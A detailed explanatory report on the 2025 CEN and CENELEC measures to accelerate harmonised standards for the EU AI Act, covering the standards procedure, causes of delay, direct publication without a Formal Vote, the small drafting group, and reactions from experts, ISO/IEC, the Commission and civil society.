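# The 2025 CEN and CENELEC measures to speed up standards for the EU AI Act

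## How AI Act standards are made and why they were late

In October 2025 the Technical Boards of CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards bodies, adopted exceptional measures to finish the overdue technical standards that support the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act). The boards allowed drafts that passed their public consultation vote to be published without the usual final vote, and asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) gives the fourth quarter of 2026 as the new target.

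CEN is the European Committee for Standardization, and CENELEC is the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardization. Their members are national standards bodies, such as AFNOR in France. Their Technical Boards oversee the technical committees that write standards.

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets rules for high-risk AI systems, including AI in certain regulated products and in sensitive uses such as hiring, education, policing and border control. Lawmakers wrote these rules in general terms. For instance, a high-risk system must reach "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but the Act gives no test for what counts as appropriate. Since 1985, EU product legislation has set the essential requirements and left the technical detail to standards, as the European Commission explained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints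 about EU institutions.

### What a harmonised standard does

A harmonised standard is a European standard that a recognised standards body writes at the Commission's request to support an EU law. If the provider of a high-risk system (broadly, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market) follows the standard, the system gains a presumption of conformity, which means authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

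For example, Article 14 of the Act requires that people can effectively oversee software that ranks job applicants. Without a harmonised standard, a company selling such software has to work out for itself what effective oversight means, and defend its answer if a regulator asks. A standard would give it specifications to follow. The company could still comply in another way, but it would then have to show that its method was good enough.

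Article 40 of the Act limits the presumption of conformity to the requirements that a harmonised standard covers. Each harmonised standard has an Annex Z, which matches its clauses to the articles of the law, and the provider must address any requirement missing from that annex separately. The Commission described the effect more broadly to the Ombudsman, writing that manufacturers who rely on cited standards are "automatically deemed compliant" with the legislation.

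The presumption of conformity begins only when the Commission cites the standard's reference in the Official Journal of the European Union. The Commission told the Ombudsman that a standard has no legal effects before then. A standard can therefore be published and on sale without giving its users legal protection. Because the Commission controls citation, any measures CEN and CENELEC take can speed up only their own part of the process.

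### The ordinary route of a European standard

The AI standards come from JTC 21, a joint technical committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. Its five working groups cover strategic advice (WG1), operational aspects such as risk and quality management (WG2), engineering (WG3), foundational and societal aspects (WG4) and cybersecurity (WG5). About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for its plenary meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, according to the December 2025 edition of the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, which a JTC 21 task group reviews.

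It is hard to tell whom these experts work for, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each of them. The Commission pointed the Ombudsman to a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group whose complaint prompted the Ombudsman's inquiry, says a few large companies dominate the work. Seven Commission officials observe JTC 21 but have no vote and do not draft the standards.

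A standard starts as a confidential working group draft. CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026) sets out the procedure from there. The foreword to this January 2026 edition does not list the clause on the stages among the essential changes from the 2025 edition. Drafting has no time limit. The committee's chair decides when a draft is ready to leave the committee, and must seek unanimity first, then consensus if that fails. The committee may decide by majority only if every effort at consensus has failed and doubt remains, and it must then record any sustained opposition.

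The draft, now with the prefix prEN, goes to the Enquiry, which lasts 12 weeks, or 16 if a member asks for the extension beforehand. During this time, anyone in a member country can comment through the national standards body, and the national members vote. In the next stage, comment resolution, the committee must consider each comment and decide what to do about it, again with no time limit. If the text needs more work than resolving comments, the committee can hold a second Enquiry, but not a third.

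The revised text then goes to the Formal Vote, which lasts 8 weeks and cannot be extended. Members vote yes or no without conditions, and must justify a no in writing. Only obvious editorial slips may be corrected at this point, although the Technical Board can approve limited technical corrections in exceptional cases. Other comments wait for the standard's next review. The Formal Vote is the members' only chance to vote on the text as revised after the comments. The ordinary rules already let a committee skip it, but only if the Enquiry vote was positive and the committee accepted no change to the technical content, in which case members have already voted on the text that will appear.

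For the voting thresholds, the edition that matters is the one from January 2025, in force when the Boards met. CEN-CENELEC (2025) there required the following, leaving abstentions out of account:

- In CEN, at least 55% of the votes cast must be in favour, and the countries behind those votes must hold at least 65% of the population of all the countries that voted.
- In CENELEC, a simple majority of the votes cast must be in favour, together with at least 71% of the weighted votes.

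CEN and CENELEC count the votes twice on standards that the Commission has requested, first for all members and then only for "Blue-type" members, those from the European Economic Area. If the Blue-type members approve a draft, it passes even if the full membership rejects it. If they reject a draft that the full membership approves, the matter goes to the Technical Board, where the Blue-type members take the final decision if there is no consensus. CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy* confirms that this double count applies at the Enquiry as well as at the Formal Vote, so an AI Act draft that follows the ordinary procedure has to pass it twice.

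After a positive Formal Vote, CEN and CENELEC check the definitive text in English, French and German and publish it as an EN. National bodies must then adopt it unchanged and withdraw any conflicting national standard, normally within six months.

The Commission carries out the last two steps. It first assesses whether the standard satisfies the law and the original request, using a checklist for "HAS assessments" that it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Among other criteria, a standard must leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests must be reproducible, and it should not interpret the law or repeat it unsuitably. The Commission often hires outside consultants for this assessment, but for the AI Act it chose to use its own staff in the AI Office, which supervises the Act, with help from its Joint Research Centre. If the standard passes, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. The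 European Parliament and member states can object afterwards, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation.

The fixed-length periods total only 20 weeks, 12 for the Enquiry and 8 for the Formal Vote. JTC 21 lost most of its time before the Enquiry, in the stage that has no fixed length.

### What the Commission asked for, and by when

The Commission requested the standards in a decision of May 2023 (M/593), which it replaced with another in June 2025 (M/613). Both decisions list the same ten subjects, which cover Articles 9 to 15 of the Act (the requirements for high-risk systems), Article 17 (the provider's quality management) and Article 43 (conformity assessment, the procedure for checking a system and its provider against the rules). JTC 21 did not assign one document to each subject.

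| Subject of the request | AI Act | Main JTC 21 drafts in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Article 9 | AI risk management |
| Governance and quality of datasets | Article 10 | Separate drafts on datasets and on bias |
| Record keeping through logs | Article 12 | prEN 18229-1; ISO/IEC 24970 |
| Transparency towards deployers | Article 13 | prEN 18229-1 |
| Human oversight | Article 14 | prEN 18229-1 |
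| Accuracy | Article 15(3) | prEN 18229-2, plus drafts on computer vision and language systems |
| Robustness | Article 15(4) | prEN 18229-2 |
| Cybersecurity | Article 15(5) | Cybersecurity specifications |
| Quality management | Article 17 | prEN 18286 |
| Conformity assessment | Article 43 | Conformity assessment framework |

Article 11, on technical documentation, has no standard of its own. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to cover it in the other standards, mainly the one on quality management.

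Article 1 of the European Commission's standardisation request, *Durchführungsbeschluss der Kommission vom 22.5.2023 über einen Normungsauftrag* (2023), set CEN and CENELEC an original deadline of 30 April 2025, a little over 23 months after the request. Euronews (2025) reported in April 2025 that the standards "were scheduled to be ready by August 2025", and other writers have treated that as the first deadline, but it was the second.

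In September 2024, CEN and CENELEC told the Commission in one of their regular reports that the work was significantly behind. The Commission responded in January 2025 with its *Draft standardisation request amending implementing decision C(2023)3215 on a standardisation request* (2025), which first proposed 31 August 2025 as the new deadline. By April, CEN and CENELEC were saying publicly that they would miss that date too and that the work would run into 2026.

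The Commission nevertheless kept the 31 August 2025 deadline in its final text, the *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which repealed the 2023 request. The deadline was then less than ten weeks away. The decision also gave CEN and CENELEC two months to submit an updated work programme, so the programme was due only about a week before the standards. The deadline appears to have been carried over from the January draft.

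One presentation dated 23 September 2025, the Council of the European Union's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), gives a conflicting new deadline of August 2026. It lists JTC 21's secretary and a CEN-CENELEC manager as contacts, so if this date is wrong, the error came from people close to the work. The text of the decision is more authoritative than the presentation.

The forecast was later than both possible deadlines. According to the September presentation, the first mature drafts would go to public consultation at the end of 2025, and the first finished standards would arrive in the third or fourth quarter of 2026. At the time, the high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, a date that has since been postponed. On that schedule, many providers would have had to comply before there was any standard to follow. The Commission would then still have had to assess and cite the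 finished standards.

### Why the drafts were late

CEN and CENELEC's explanation for the delay in the September presentation is that the standards are technically complex and the first of their kind, that agreement among many different interests takes time, and that the committee's popularity brought in many experts who were new to drafting standards.

The Commission has accepted the first of these in its own legal texts. In the January 2025 draft it noted that nobody had yet written detailed test methods, of the kind that product safety law relies on, for risks to fundamental rights. A laboratory can test a toy for lead, but it has no comparable procedure for deciding whether a system that screens benefit claims treats people fairly enough, and part of that question is not technical. The European Ombudsman made the same point in her inquiry, saying that CEN and CENELEC have to deal with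 "broader discretionary choices" about how high-risk systems should be designed and used.

Such choices are slow to settle by consensus, as the risk management draft shows. JTC 21 had a provisional text to send to the Commission in February 2025, and in April the working group expected a committee ballot soon. In December the group was still finishing what ETUC called an intensive review of more than 400 "reconsideration requests", apparently requests to revisit points on which the group had already taken a position. At ten minutes each, 400 requests would take about 67 hours of meetings. The group was also still reviewing the annexes and clarifying to whom the standard applies, although it had set aside a planned catalogue of risks to save time. All this came before the Enquiry, after which the ordinary route would bring more comments from the public and the national members.

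At the Copenhagen plenary, however, Commission representatives linked the delays largely to "a shortage of technical expertise", according to the ETUC newsletter. Such a shortage is possible even with some 200 people registered for a single meeting, because not everyone who attends a working group can write a testable requirement. Other evidence also suggests a shortage. The same newsletter appealed for more contributions to the dataset standard, and ETUC's April edition had reported two new guidance papers for JTC 21 members, one on running meetings with large numbers of experts and the other on managing the stress of heavy workloads. A committee can have too many participants and too few drafters, so the Commission's diagnosis and the remark about inexperienced experts may well describe the same problem.

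Quality was also a problem. In February 2025 about a dozen officials from the Commission's digital department and the Joint Research Centre reviewed the drafts against the checklist for HAS assessments. The Commission later told the Ombudsman that this review covered "all draft harmonised standards". But according to ETUC's account from the time, JTC 21 submitted only six provisional drafts, on trustworthiness, risk management, cybersecurity, datasets, quality management and bias, and by April the Commission had returned preliminary assessments of five. The six did not include conformity assessment, one of the ten subjects.

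The officials mainly found faults in how detailed the technical requirements were, in the structure and scope of the documents, and in how the documents fitted together. Problems of fit are predictable when five working groups write parts of one system, because the risk management standard has to connect with those on data, oversight and cybersecurity without gaps or contradictions. JTC 21 set up a group to look for such inconsistencies, and at the end of 2025 it still expected to find some. When the Commission reviewed the cybersecurity draft again in autumn 2025, it asked for so many improvements that the drafting team began what ETUC described as a comprehensive redraft.

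Adopting existing international standards might have saved some of this work. CEN and CENELEC have long-standing agreements with the international bodies ISO and IEC that let them adopt international texts as European ones, and the Commission mentioned this option in its 2023 request. The obvious candidate was ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI within an organisation. The Commission examined whether it could serve for Article 17 and ruled it unsuitable, finding "foundational differences" in how the two texts define risk and in the purpose of their management systems. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, including harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. JTC 21 therefore had to write its own quality management standard, prEN 18286. It was the first of the requested documents to reach the Enquiry, in autumn 2025, six months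 after the original deadline for the whole set.

Starting before the law was final must also have delayed the drafters, though it is impossible to say by how many months. Neither the September presentation nor the Commission's reported remarks in Copenhagen mention this. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, when the AI Act was still a proposal under negotiation, and the final law appeared in July 2024. For more than half of the time they had originally been given, the drafters were therefore working towards a law whose wording could still change. The Commission did not replace the detailed requirements for the standards with a version that matched the final law until June 2025.

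The Commission replied to the Ombudsman that it was "aware and concerned" about the delay and had urged CEN and CENELEC to act. It said it might also issue its own guidance to fill the gap, but that it had no plans at that stage for common specifications, the substitute technical rules that Article 41 of the Act allows it to adopt when standards are missing or deficient.

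## What the Technical Boards changed

CEN and CENELEC first tried milder measures. The September 2025 presentation to the Council of the European Union lists shorter administrative processing times, extra resources, and a request that national bodies submit only high-quality comments that reflect a national consensus. The Technical Boards then took two decisions, one on 30 September and the other at a joint meeting on 14 to 16 October. Public information about these decisions comes mainly from CEN-CENELEC's statement of 23 October and the November edition of ETUC's newsletter, which is not an official source for either body.

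### The pause on new projects

Normally, national members, technical committees, the Commission and some outside organisations can propose new standards. Under CEN-CENELEC's Internal Regulations, the Technical Board decides which proposals to take up, and at least five members must commit to taking part. On 30 September the Boards postponed the registration of any new JTC 21 proposal not directly linked to the Commission's request, although they acknowledged that some of these proposals met a market need. The pause lasts until the requested standards have been through the Enquiry. ETUC reported that in practice a working group must finish resolving the Enquiry comments before starting anything new.

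The existing rules allowed the pause, since they make the Board responsible for keeping each committee to "a limited number of practicable projects". The pause could keep experts from taking on new work, but it did not release them from work already under way. For example, a draft on the competence of professional AI ethicists, which is not among the ten requested subjects, had gone to the Enquiry on 18 September and stayed there until 11 December.

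### Publication without a Formal Vote

According to ETUC, the October package allows a draft to be published directly, without a Formal Vote, if the Enquiry vote is positive. CEN-CENELEC stated that any comments from the Enquiry are then left for the next version of the standard, which JTC 21 is to start preparing immediately after publication. The package covers the standards that the Commission requested under M/593 and M/613. Direct publication therefore seems to have been available for other drafts besides the six most delayed, including the quality management standard prEN 18286, which was about to enter the Enquiry.

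CEN and CENELEC did not invent this shortcut for AI. It dates from CEN's *Decision BT 35/2014* (2014), which attached a weighted vote to the Enquiry and let committees skip the Formal Vote on drafts submitted from January 2015. The purpose, according to CEN's *BT actions to speed up the development of European Standards*, was to give flexibility to projects whose members agree early. The rule now stands in clause 11.2.2 of the Internal Regulations and is open to committees in every field. The procedure that CEN had in place in November 2025 attaches these conditions:

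- The Enquiry vote is positive, and the committee has accepted no technical changes.
- The committee has analysed every comment and decided what to do about it, even if the country that sent it voted yes.
- The committee agrees to skip the vote by a simple majority, in a four-week consultation.
- The committee has resolved any negative HAS assessment.

CENELEC's *HAS assessment process (Innovative process)* sets much the same conditions for harmonised standards. If a draft meets them, CEN publishes the Enquiry text with only editorial corrections.

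The October package keeps the positive vote but appears to change the order of the other steps, so that the committee can skip the Formal Vote and publish the standard before dealing with the comments. A committee could reconcile this with clause 11.2.2 by reading every comment and formally accepting none for the current edition, even the good ones. It is not certain that the Boards intended this. Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex, in *European standard-setters to hand delayed AI standards to selected experts*, that the decisions would fast-track some standards "disregarding the comments received".

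It is also unclear whether JTC 21 can choose to hold the Formal Vote after a positive outcome. ETUC wrote of "allowing" direct publication, whereas CEN-CENELEC wrote that the vote "is therefore skipped". Nor is it clear whether the condition on HAS assessments still applies. CEN wrote it for assessments by the Commission's outside consultants, but the Commission's own staff assess the AI standards, and neither public account of the package mentions the condition. If it does apply, a negative assessment from the AI Office would be enough to send a draft to the Formal Vote.

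Postponing the comments can leave errors in the published standard, because committees correct a draft's errors when they resolve comments. For example, the Enquiry might reveal that two laboratories can apply the same robustness test to the same system and get different results. Ordinarily, the working group would rewrite the test and members would vote on the corrected text. On the shortened route, the faulty test would go into the published standard, national bodies would have to adopt it unchanged, and companies might build their compliance work around it before the next version replaces it. The Commission might also refuse to cite the standard, since reproducible tests are one of its criteria, and companies would then gain no presumption of conformity from its earlier publication.

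Two other checks disappear with the Formal Vote. Under CENELEC's procedure, a harmonised standard gets a quality check and a new assessment after the committee revises it and before members vote. The Formal Vote also lets ANEC, ECOS and ETUC, the EU-funded bodies that represent consumers, the environment and workers, submit a second formal Opinion, according to CEN's *Formal Vote*. They have no vote, but they can submit the first Opinion during the Enquiry. These three bodies and SBS, which represents small firms, are called the Annex III organisations, after an annex to the EU's standardisation regulation (not the AI Act's own Annex III, which lists high-risk uses).

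The main safeguard left is the Enquiry vote. CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote* advises a member with technical comments to vote yes only if it could accept the draft without the changes it requests, because the committee might skip the Formal Vote. This advice matters much more with direct publication, since a member that supports a draft but wants a serious error fixed can no longer vote yes and expect a correction. It has to accept the error for now or vote against a standard that is already late.

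Members who vote against a draft may also have to wait for the next version to have their objections addressed, because CEN's thresholds allow a draft to pass with up to 45% of the votes cast against it. CEN-CENELEC recommends that committees keep the Formal Vote in one case, when the full membership approves a draft at the Enquiry but the members from the European Economic Area reject it.

CEN-CENELEC's *Improving the EN Development Process* describes a reform that will make direct publication after a positive Enquiry, without a Formal Vote, the default in all fields from the first quarter of 2027. None of these documents records how often committees in other fields skip the vote now. Under the reform, if a committee gives no answer within six weeks of the Enquiry, CEN and CENELEC's central office will publish the standard. The committee must still consider all the comments before publication,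 a step the AI package appears to postpone, and must hold a Formal Vote if it agrees to technical changes.

### The drafting group and its six drafts

A working group normally writes the draft. Before the draft goes to the committee, the convenor judges, with the group's agreement, whether there is consensus. CEN defines consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. Participants must also try to take all views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments.

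The Boards asked JTC 21 to have a small drafting group finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive each draft "for information and final comments" before the Enquiry. The Internal Regulations provide for informal ad hoc groups only for preparatory tasks, so this arrangement largely reverses the usual roles of the small group and the working group. CEN-CENELEC described a single drafting group, while ETUC wrote of "groups", which would make sense for drafts that belong to different working groups.

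The only published criterion for membership is that experts must already be active. Neither account specifies the group's size, who picks its members, or any required balance between industry and other interests. The choice of members matters because this small group would settle most of the wording. After some experts raised concerns, JTC 21's chair worked with the convenors and project leaders on an implementation plan, which ETUC said took the concerns into account. The plan may have covered how members are selected, but ETUC did not describe its contents.

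It is just as unclear how much a working group could still change. It could comment on a draft, but neither account includes a requirement that the drafting group accept its comments or that the working group agree before the draft went further. The words "for information" suggest that the working group's agreement was not necessary. But CEN-CENELEC stated that each draft would follow the normal route to the Enquiry, so the chair would still have to seek consensus in the full committee, where national delegations decide. An expert who failed to persuade the drafting group could still try to persuade a national body to oppose the draft.

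If a draft went through both procedures, working group experts could comment before the Enquiry and the public could comment during it, but neither would be assured that JTC 21 would act on their comments before publication. The first edition might then be very close to what the drafting group wrote.

CEN and CENELEC did not name the six drafts. *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a summary by the law firm CMS, lists their subjects as trustworthiness, datasets and bias. These subjects suggest four documents, because JTC 21 had split its trustworthiness standard in two. ETUC's account of where the drafts stood in November 2025 gives some clues about the other two. The last column below is an inference from these sources.

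| Draft | State in November 2025 | Among the six? |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-1 (logging, transparency, human oversight) | Drafting in progress under a new scope | Very likely |
| prEN 18229-2 (accuracy, robustness) | Drafting in progress under a new scope | Very likely |
| Datasets | Working draft due in December | Very likely |
| Bias | Working draft due in December | Very likely |
| Risk management | Working group still going through reconsideration requests | Possible |
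| Computer vision | Committee draft due in November | Possible |
| Conformity assessment | No news in the newsletter | Possible |
| Cybersecurity | With the Commission for a preview before the Enquiry | Less likely |
| Language systems (prEN ISO/IEC 23282) | In committee consultation, with ISO and IEC in the lead | Unlikely |
| AI system logging (ISO/IEC 24970) | International ballot about to open, with ISO in the lead | Unlikely |
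| prEN 18286 (quality management) | In the Enquiry until 22 January 2026 | No |

### One draft on both routes

This example shows where direct publication saves time for a hypothetical draft that leaves its working group on 2 March 2026 and receives a positive Enquiry vote. The figures are in weeks.

| Stage | Ordinary route | Shortened route | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing | 5 | 5 | CEN's standard allowance |
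| Translation and national preparation | 8 | 8 | CEN's standard allowance |
| Enquiry | 12 | 12 | Internal Regulations |
| Resolving comments and revising the text | 34 | 0 | Assumption |
| Committee decision to skip the Formal Vote | 0 | 4 | Assumption that CEN's usual consultation still applies |
| Formal Vote | 8 | 0 | Internal Regulations |
| Ratification | 4 | 4 | One month, rounded |
| **Total** | **71** | **33** | |

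The 34 weeks for comments are the fixed period committees had for this stage before the change described in CEN's *Flexible standards development process (for EN only)* (2021) let them set their own. CEN counts the month for ratification from the circulation of the positive result or from the decision to skip the vote. The table leaves out final proofreading and translation, which both routes require.

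On these figures, direct publication saves 38 weeks. The draft would be ready in mid-October 2026 instead of mid-July 2027, so only direct publication would meet the target of the fourth quarter of 2026. Dropping the Formal Vote saves only 4 of the 38 weeks, because the committee consultation that replaces it takes half as long. The other 34 weeks come from not resolving the comments. If resolving them took 17 weeks, the total saving would fall to 21 weeks.

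By October 2026, CEN had cut the vote from 8 weeks to 4, the same length as the consultation on whether to skip it. So when a draft skips the vote now, nearly all the time saved comes from postponing the comments.

Faster administration can also save considerable time without removing a vote or a chance to comment. JTC 21's working group on operational aspects agreed on the text of prEN 18286 on 14 October 2025, and its Enquiry was due to close on 22 January 2026. If the Enquiry ran for the normal 12 weeks, it opened on 30 October, 16 days after the agreement, whereas CEN normally allows 13 weeks for editing and translation. At that pace, and with 17 weeks for comments, the ordinary route in the example would also have ended in late December 2026, but with no time left for proofreading.

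### The delays that remain

Direct publication saves time only after the Enquiry ends, but most of JTC 21's delay came before the Enquiry began. The Boards intended the drafting group to help with that earlier stage, and a small group can usually agree on wording faster than a large one. But the drafting group's members were already working on the standards, so it added no new expertise, and questions about fundamental rights are no easier for a smaller group to resolve.

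The checks before the Enquiry remain too. Under CENELEC's procedure, a mature draft of a harmonised standard first goes through a quality check of 15 working days. The committee then has 4 weeks to revise the draft, and the assessment normally takes another 35 days. If the AI drafts keep to the usual timetable, these steps take about 12 weeks in total.

After publication, the Commission has to assess the standard and cite it. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Unlocking Europe's Prosperity*, citation took an average of 0.9 years in 2024 and 0.7 years in 2026. At the 2026 average, the hypothetical standard ready in mid-October 2026 would not give a presumption of conformity until about July 2027. The AI Office could be faster because it has followed the drafting closely, or slower, especially if JTC 21 had left faults pointed out in the Enquiry comments for the next version.

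## Who objected, who approved and what they argued

The first public objections to the measures came from people who were writing the standards. On 22 October 2025, six days after the Technical Boards' meeting ended, Bertuzzi reported "strong opposition" among the specialists involved. The next day, MLex published a letter of protest from the leaders of several AI standards projects and, about an hour later, the official, publicly available statement in which CEN and CENELEC defended the package. Only MLex subscribers can read the full letter, and the free summary doesn't identify the signatories or the rules they cited.

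### Consensus and the internal rules

According to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025), the project leaders objected to "handpicked experts" finishing the most delayed standards. They considered this contrary to CEN and CENELEC's internal rules and to the core principles of standardisation. Project leaders steer the drafting of individual standards, so they knew the process well, but some may have stood to lose control of their drafts to the new group.

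CEN and CENELEC answered that the package was "an exceptional and temporary measure". They said the working groups would still receive each draft and the Enquiry would remain open to all national members and stakeholders. MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025) presents the statement as a defence of a departure from consensus. CEN and CENELEC did not describe it that way, and listed consensus among the principles that "remain at the heart of European standardization".

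The written rules support the project leaders' position on the drafting group. CEN guidance describes the consensus of all interested parties, including industry, authorities and civil society, as "an essential required characteristic" of a European standard. The first check for consensus takes place in the working group, before the draft moves on. Finishing a draft also goes beyond the preparatory tasks that the Internal Regulations allow informal ad hoc groups to do. The open Enquiry only partly resolves this objection, because by then the drafting group has already chosen between competing wordings. National members and the public can comment on those choices, but if the vote is positive, their comments are held over until the next version.

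CEN and CENELEC have a stronger case on the Formal Vote. In a note attached to the European Commission's reply to the Ombudsman, they cited clause 11.2.1.1, under which a European standard goes through a public enquiry "followed by a Formal Vote". But committees could already skip that vote if they made no technical changes, so the doubtful part is postponing the comments.

The Boards might also have had the power to make an exception, because they oversee every technical committee and the rules belong to two private bodies. However, the October statement names no clause that allows the Boards to set the rules aside.

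EU law adds a little to the objectors' case. A recital of the EU's standardisation regulation lists consensus among the founding principles of European standardisation, although a recital creates no duty by itself. Article 5 of the regulation requires CEN and CENELEC to encourage and facilitate the participation of small firms, consumers, and environmental and social groups. Under the AI standardisation request, they must also report to the Commission every six months on how they have done so. Because Article 5 requires participation rather than agreement, the October package would be most vulnerable under it if the drafting group left those interests out.

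The word "temporary" is also questionable. The October statement gives no end date, and CEN and CENELEC have since decided to publish standards in all fields without a Formal Vote by default from 2027. The word describes the drafting group and the postponed comments more accurately, because neither is part of that reform.

The extent of the opposition is unclear. ETUC wrote that "some experts" in the working groups had concerns, and CMS reported that several committee members had warned of damage to consensus. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, described "heated debates" over working methods, participation rules and governance. In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, he attributed them to a tension between meeting the August 2026 deadline and producing sound standards with broad support. He did not take a side or mention the October package by name.

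Project leaders worked on the chair's implementation plan, so some of the letter's signatories may have helped decide how JTC 21 would carry out the measures.

### International alignment

The dispute soon spread beyond Europe. *EU AI standard setters' pause of consensus process has international fallout* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported on 27 October that the AI committee of ISO and IEC had decided not to develop two standards for the AI Act in parallel with CEN and CENELEC, after the United States and others opposed CEN's leadership of the work. This account rests on press reporting alone. The timing is consistent with it, since the ISO/IEC committee held its plenary meeting in Sydney from 20 to 24 October, the week after the Boards met. ETUC's newsletter does not mention the decision, but it covered only selected topics and none of its contributors attended the Sydney meeting.

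In parallel development, either the international or the European side leads the drafting, and the members of both vote on the same text. If both approve it, it becomes an international and a European standard. A company that sells a camera system in Germany and Japan could then test the system's accuracy once, whereas separate standards may require it to test twice.

MLex's free summary does not name the two standards. The objection to CEN's leadership suggests that the European side would have led them. That makes the two natural language processing drafts unlikely candidates, because in November ETUC still listed them as parallel projects led by ISO and IEC. The two computer vision drafts, one on evaluation methods and one on a taxonomy of tasks, are a plausible pair because they closely mirror the natural language drafts. The drafts on datasets and bias would also fit, and there is not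 enough evidence to choose between them.

The refusal could make it harder for companies to use one standard worldwide, but it did not necessarily delay the European standards. Parallel work would have added another set of votes and given countries outside the EU a say in texts that must match EU law. It would also have been awkward to combine with the October package, because the two standards would differ if CEN published a text before dealing with the comments while ISO revised its own.

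The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, an American policy organisation, made the broader case against the measures in *Brussels regulatory assertiveness collides with standards development process diplomacy*. It argues that standards help goods and services move between countries and lend credibility to public contracts and trade arrangements, and that they are accepted because they are developed by consensus. It therefore thinks other standards bodies have reason to worry when Europe bypasses consensus to meet a legal deadline.

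The criticism is fair as a warning about precedent, but the Center overstates the change when it writes that CEN and CENELEC decided to "abandon" the consensus process. The chair of JTC 21 still has to seek consensus in the full committee, and national members still vote at the Enquiry.

Cooperation with ISO and IEC also continued on other projects. ETUC's December newsletter reported that CEN and CENELEC had opened an Enquiry on 20 November on adopting the international management standard ISO/IEC 42001, and that a joint project on classifying AI methods had passed a committee ballot. European leadership was not at issue in either case because ISO and IEC had written or were leading both texts.

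### Speed and the Commission's alternatives

The Commission was the most important supporter of the measures. It had urged CEN and CENELEC to act on the delays, and its representatives expressed support for the Boards' decisions at the Copenhagen plenary in November 2025. This support had no formal role in the procedure. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission called the standards bodies' organisation and rules of procedure "internal matters", but said it must ensure that these bodies develop harmonised standards in line with EU law. Some procedural complaints were therefore still its concern.

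In Copenhagen, the Commission's representatives also confirmed that the Commission would carry out HAS assessments of all the requested standards before their Enquiry. This is an important safeguard for direct publication, because CEN and CENELEC will then publish the same text that enters the Enquiry. An early assessment can catch conflicts between that text and the AI Act, but not faults that emerge only when outside specialists comment on the draft.

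The Commission had been considering what to do without standards since at least April 2025, when its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Euronews that it might offer "temporary alternative solutions" to guide companies (Kroet, *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed*). Regnier said that the standards are not mandatory and that companies can develop high-risk systems without them, although standards would make compliance "much easier". By February 2026 the Commission was still considering guidance, and noted that any alternative would have to be available by the time the legal obligations applied.

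Unlike guidance, which can explain what the law requires, common specifications give a company that follows them the presumption of conformity. Article 41 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the Commission write them if requested standards miss their deadline and the Commission does not expect to cite suitable ones within a reasonable period. The deadline of 31 August 2025 had passed about six weeks before the Boards' October meeting, so the first condition was met. The second was a matter of judgement and became harder to satisfy once CEN and CENELEC promised the standards for late 2026.

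In February 2026 the Commission had no plans for common specifications, but said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. It said it valued standardisation for reflecting the state of the art and "the consensus by industry and societal players". That reason is weaker if a small group decides most of the wording. But the October package still let the national standards bodies vote, whereas common specifications would have taken the drafting away from JTC 21 and given those bodies no vote.

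No industry association appears to have published a position on the October measures, although industry had an obvious interest in early standards. The positions on record concern the wider system. In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, Adach (2026) welcomed the Commission's October 2026 proposal for a new standardisation regulation on behalf of OpenForum Europe, a technology policy group in Brussels. The proposal is meant to speed up standards development and give smaller companies more representation (EUbusiness, *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness*, 2026). Support for faster standards in general does not imply support for a closed drafting group.

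Small firms have no documented position on the package either, although SBS, which represents them, convenes the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. Small firms have reasons to favour either side. Few can afford to work out their own method of compliance, so they need a standard early, but few can afford to rebuild their procedures when a corrected edition soon follows.

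### Consumers, workers and other civil society groups

CEN and CENELEC said they took the decision "in consultation with" the Annex III organisations. They did not report how the organisations responded, and neither ANEC nor ETUC appears to have published an opinion for or against the measures. ETUC's newsletter describes the measures neutrally and is not an official ETUC position. ETUC's account of the Copenhagen plenary, published as CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*, mentions the measures in one sentence and does not criticise them.

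ANEC's public work at the time was about the content of the standards. At a webinar on 3 October, before the package, it presented a checklist for judging whether AI standards protect fundamental rights. A second webinar, in December, covered vulnerable consumers. Several other civil society organisations, including Equinet, a network of equality bodies, and the 5Rights Foundation, which campaigns for children's rights online, attended the Copenhagen plenary. They have no documented position on the measures either.

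A group that disagreed with the package might have preferred to say so inside the committee, so its public silence does not show that it approved. JTC 21's working documents are confidential, and CEN-CENELEC's code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about one another.

These organisations had more to lose from a closed drafting group than large companies did. They have no vote at the Enquiry, so the working groups are where they can argue directly for a particular wording. ANEC had experts in all five working groups, whereas ECOS mostly monitored the work from outside. A company whose expert is left out of the drafting group can still lobby several national standards bodies through its local offices. The Annex III organisations find this harder, and their means are modest. The Commission pays ETUC an average of €366,000 a year, and ANEC €1.37 million, for standardisation work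 in all fields.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman on 16 July 2025 about the Commission's oversight of how the AI standards are made. The complaint was not directed at CEN and CENELEC, and it did not challenge the October package of measures, which came three months later.

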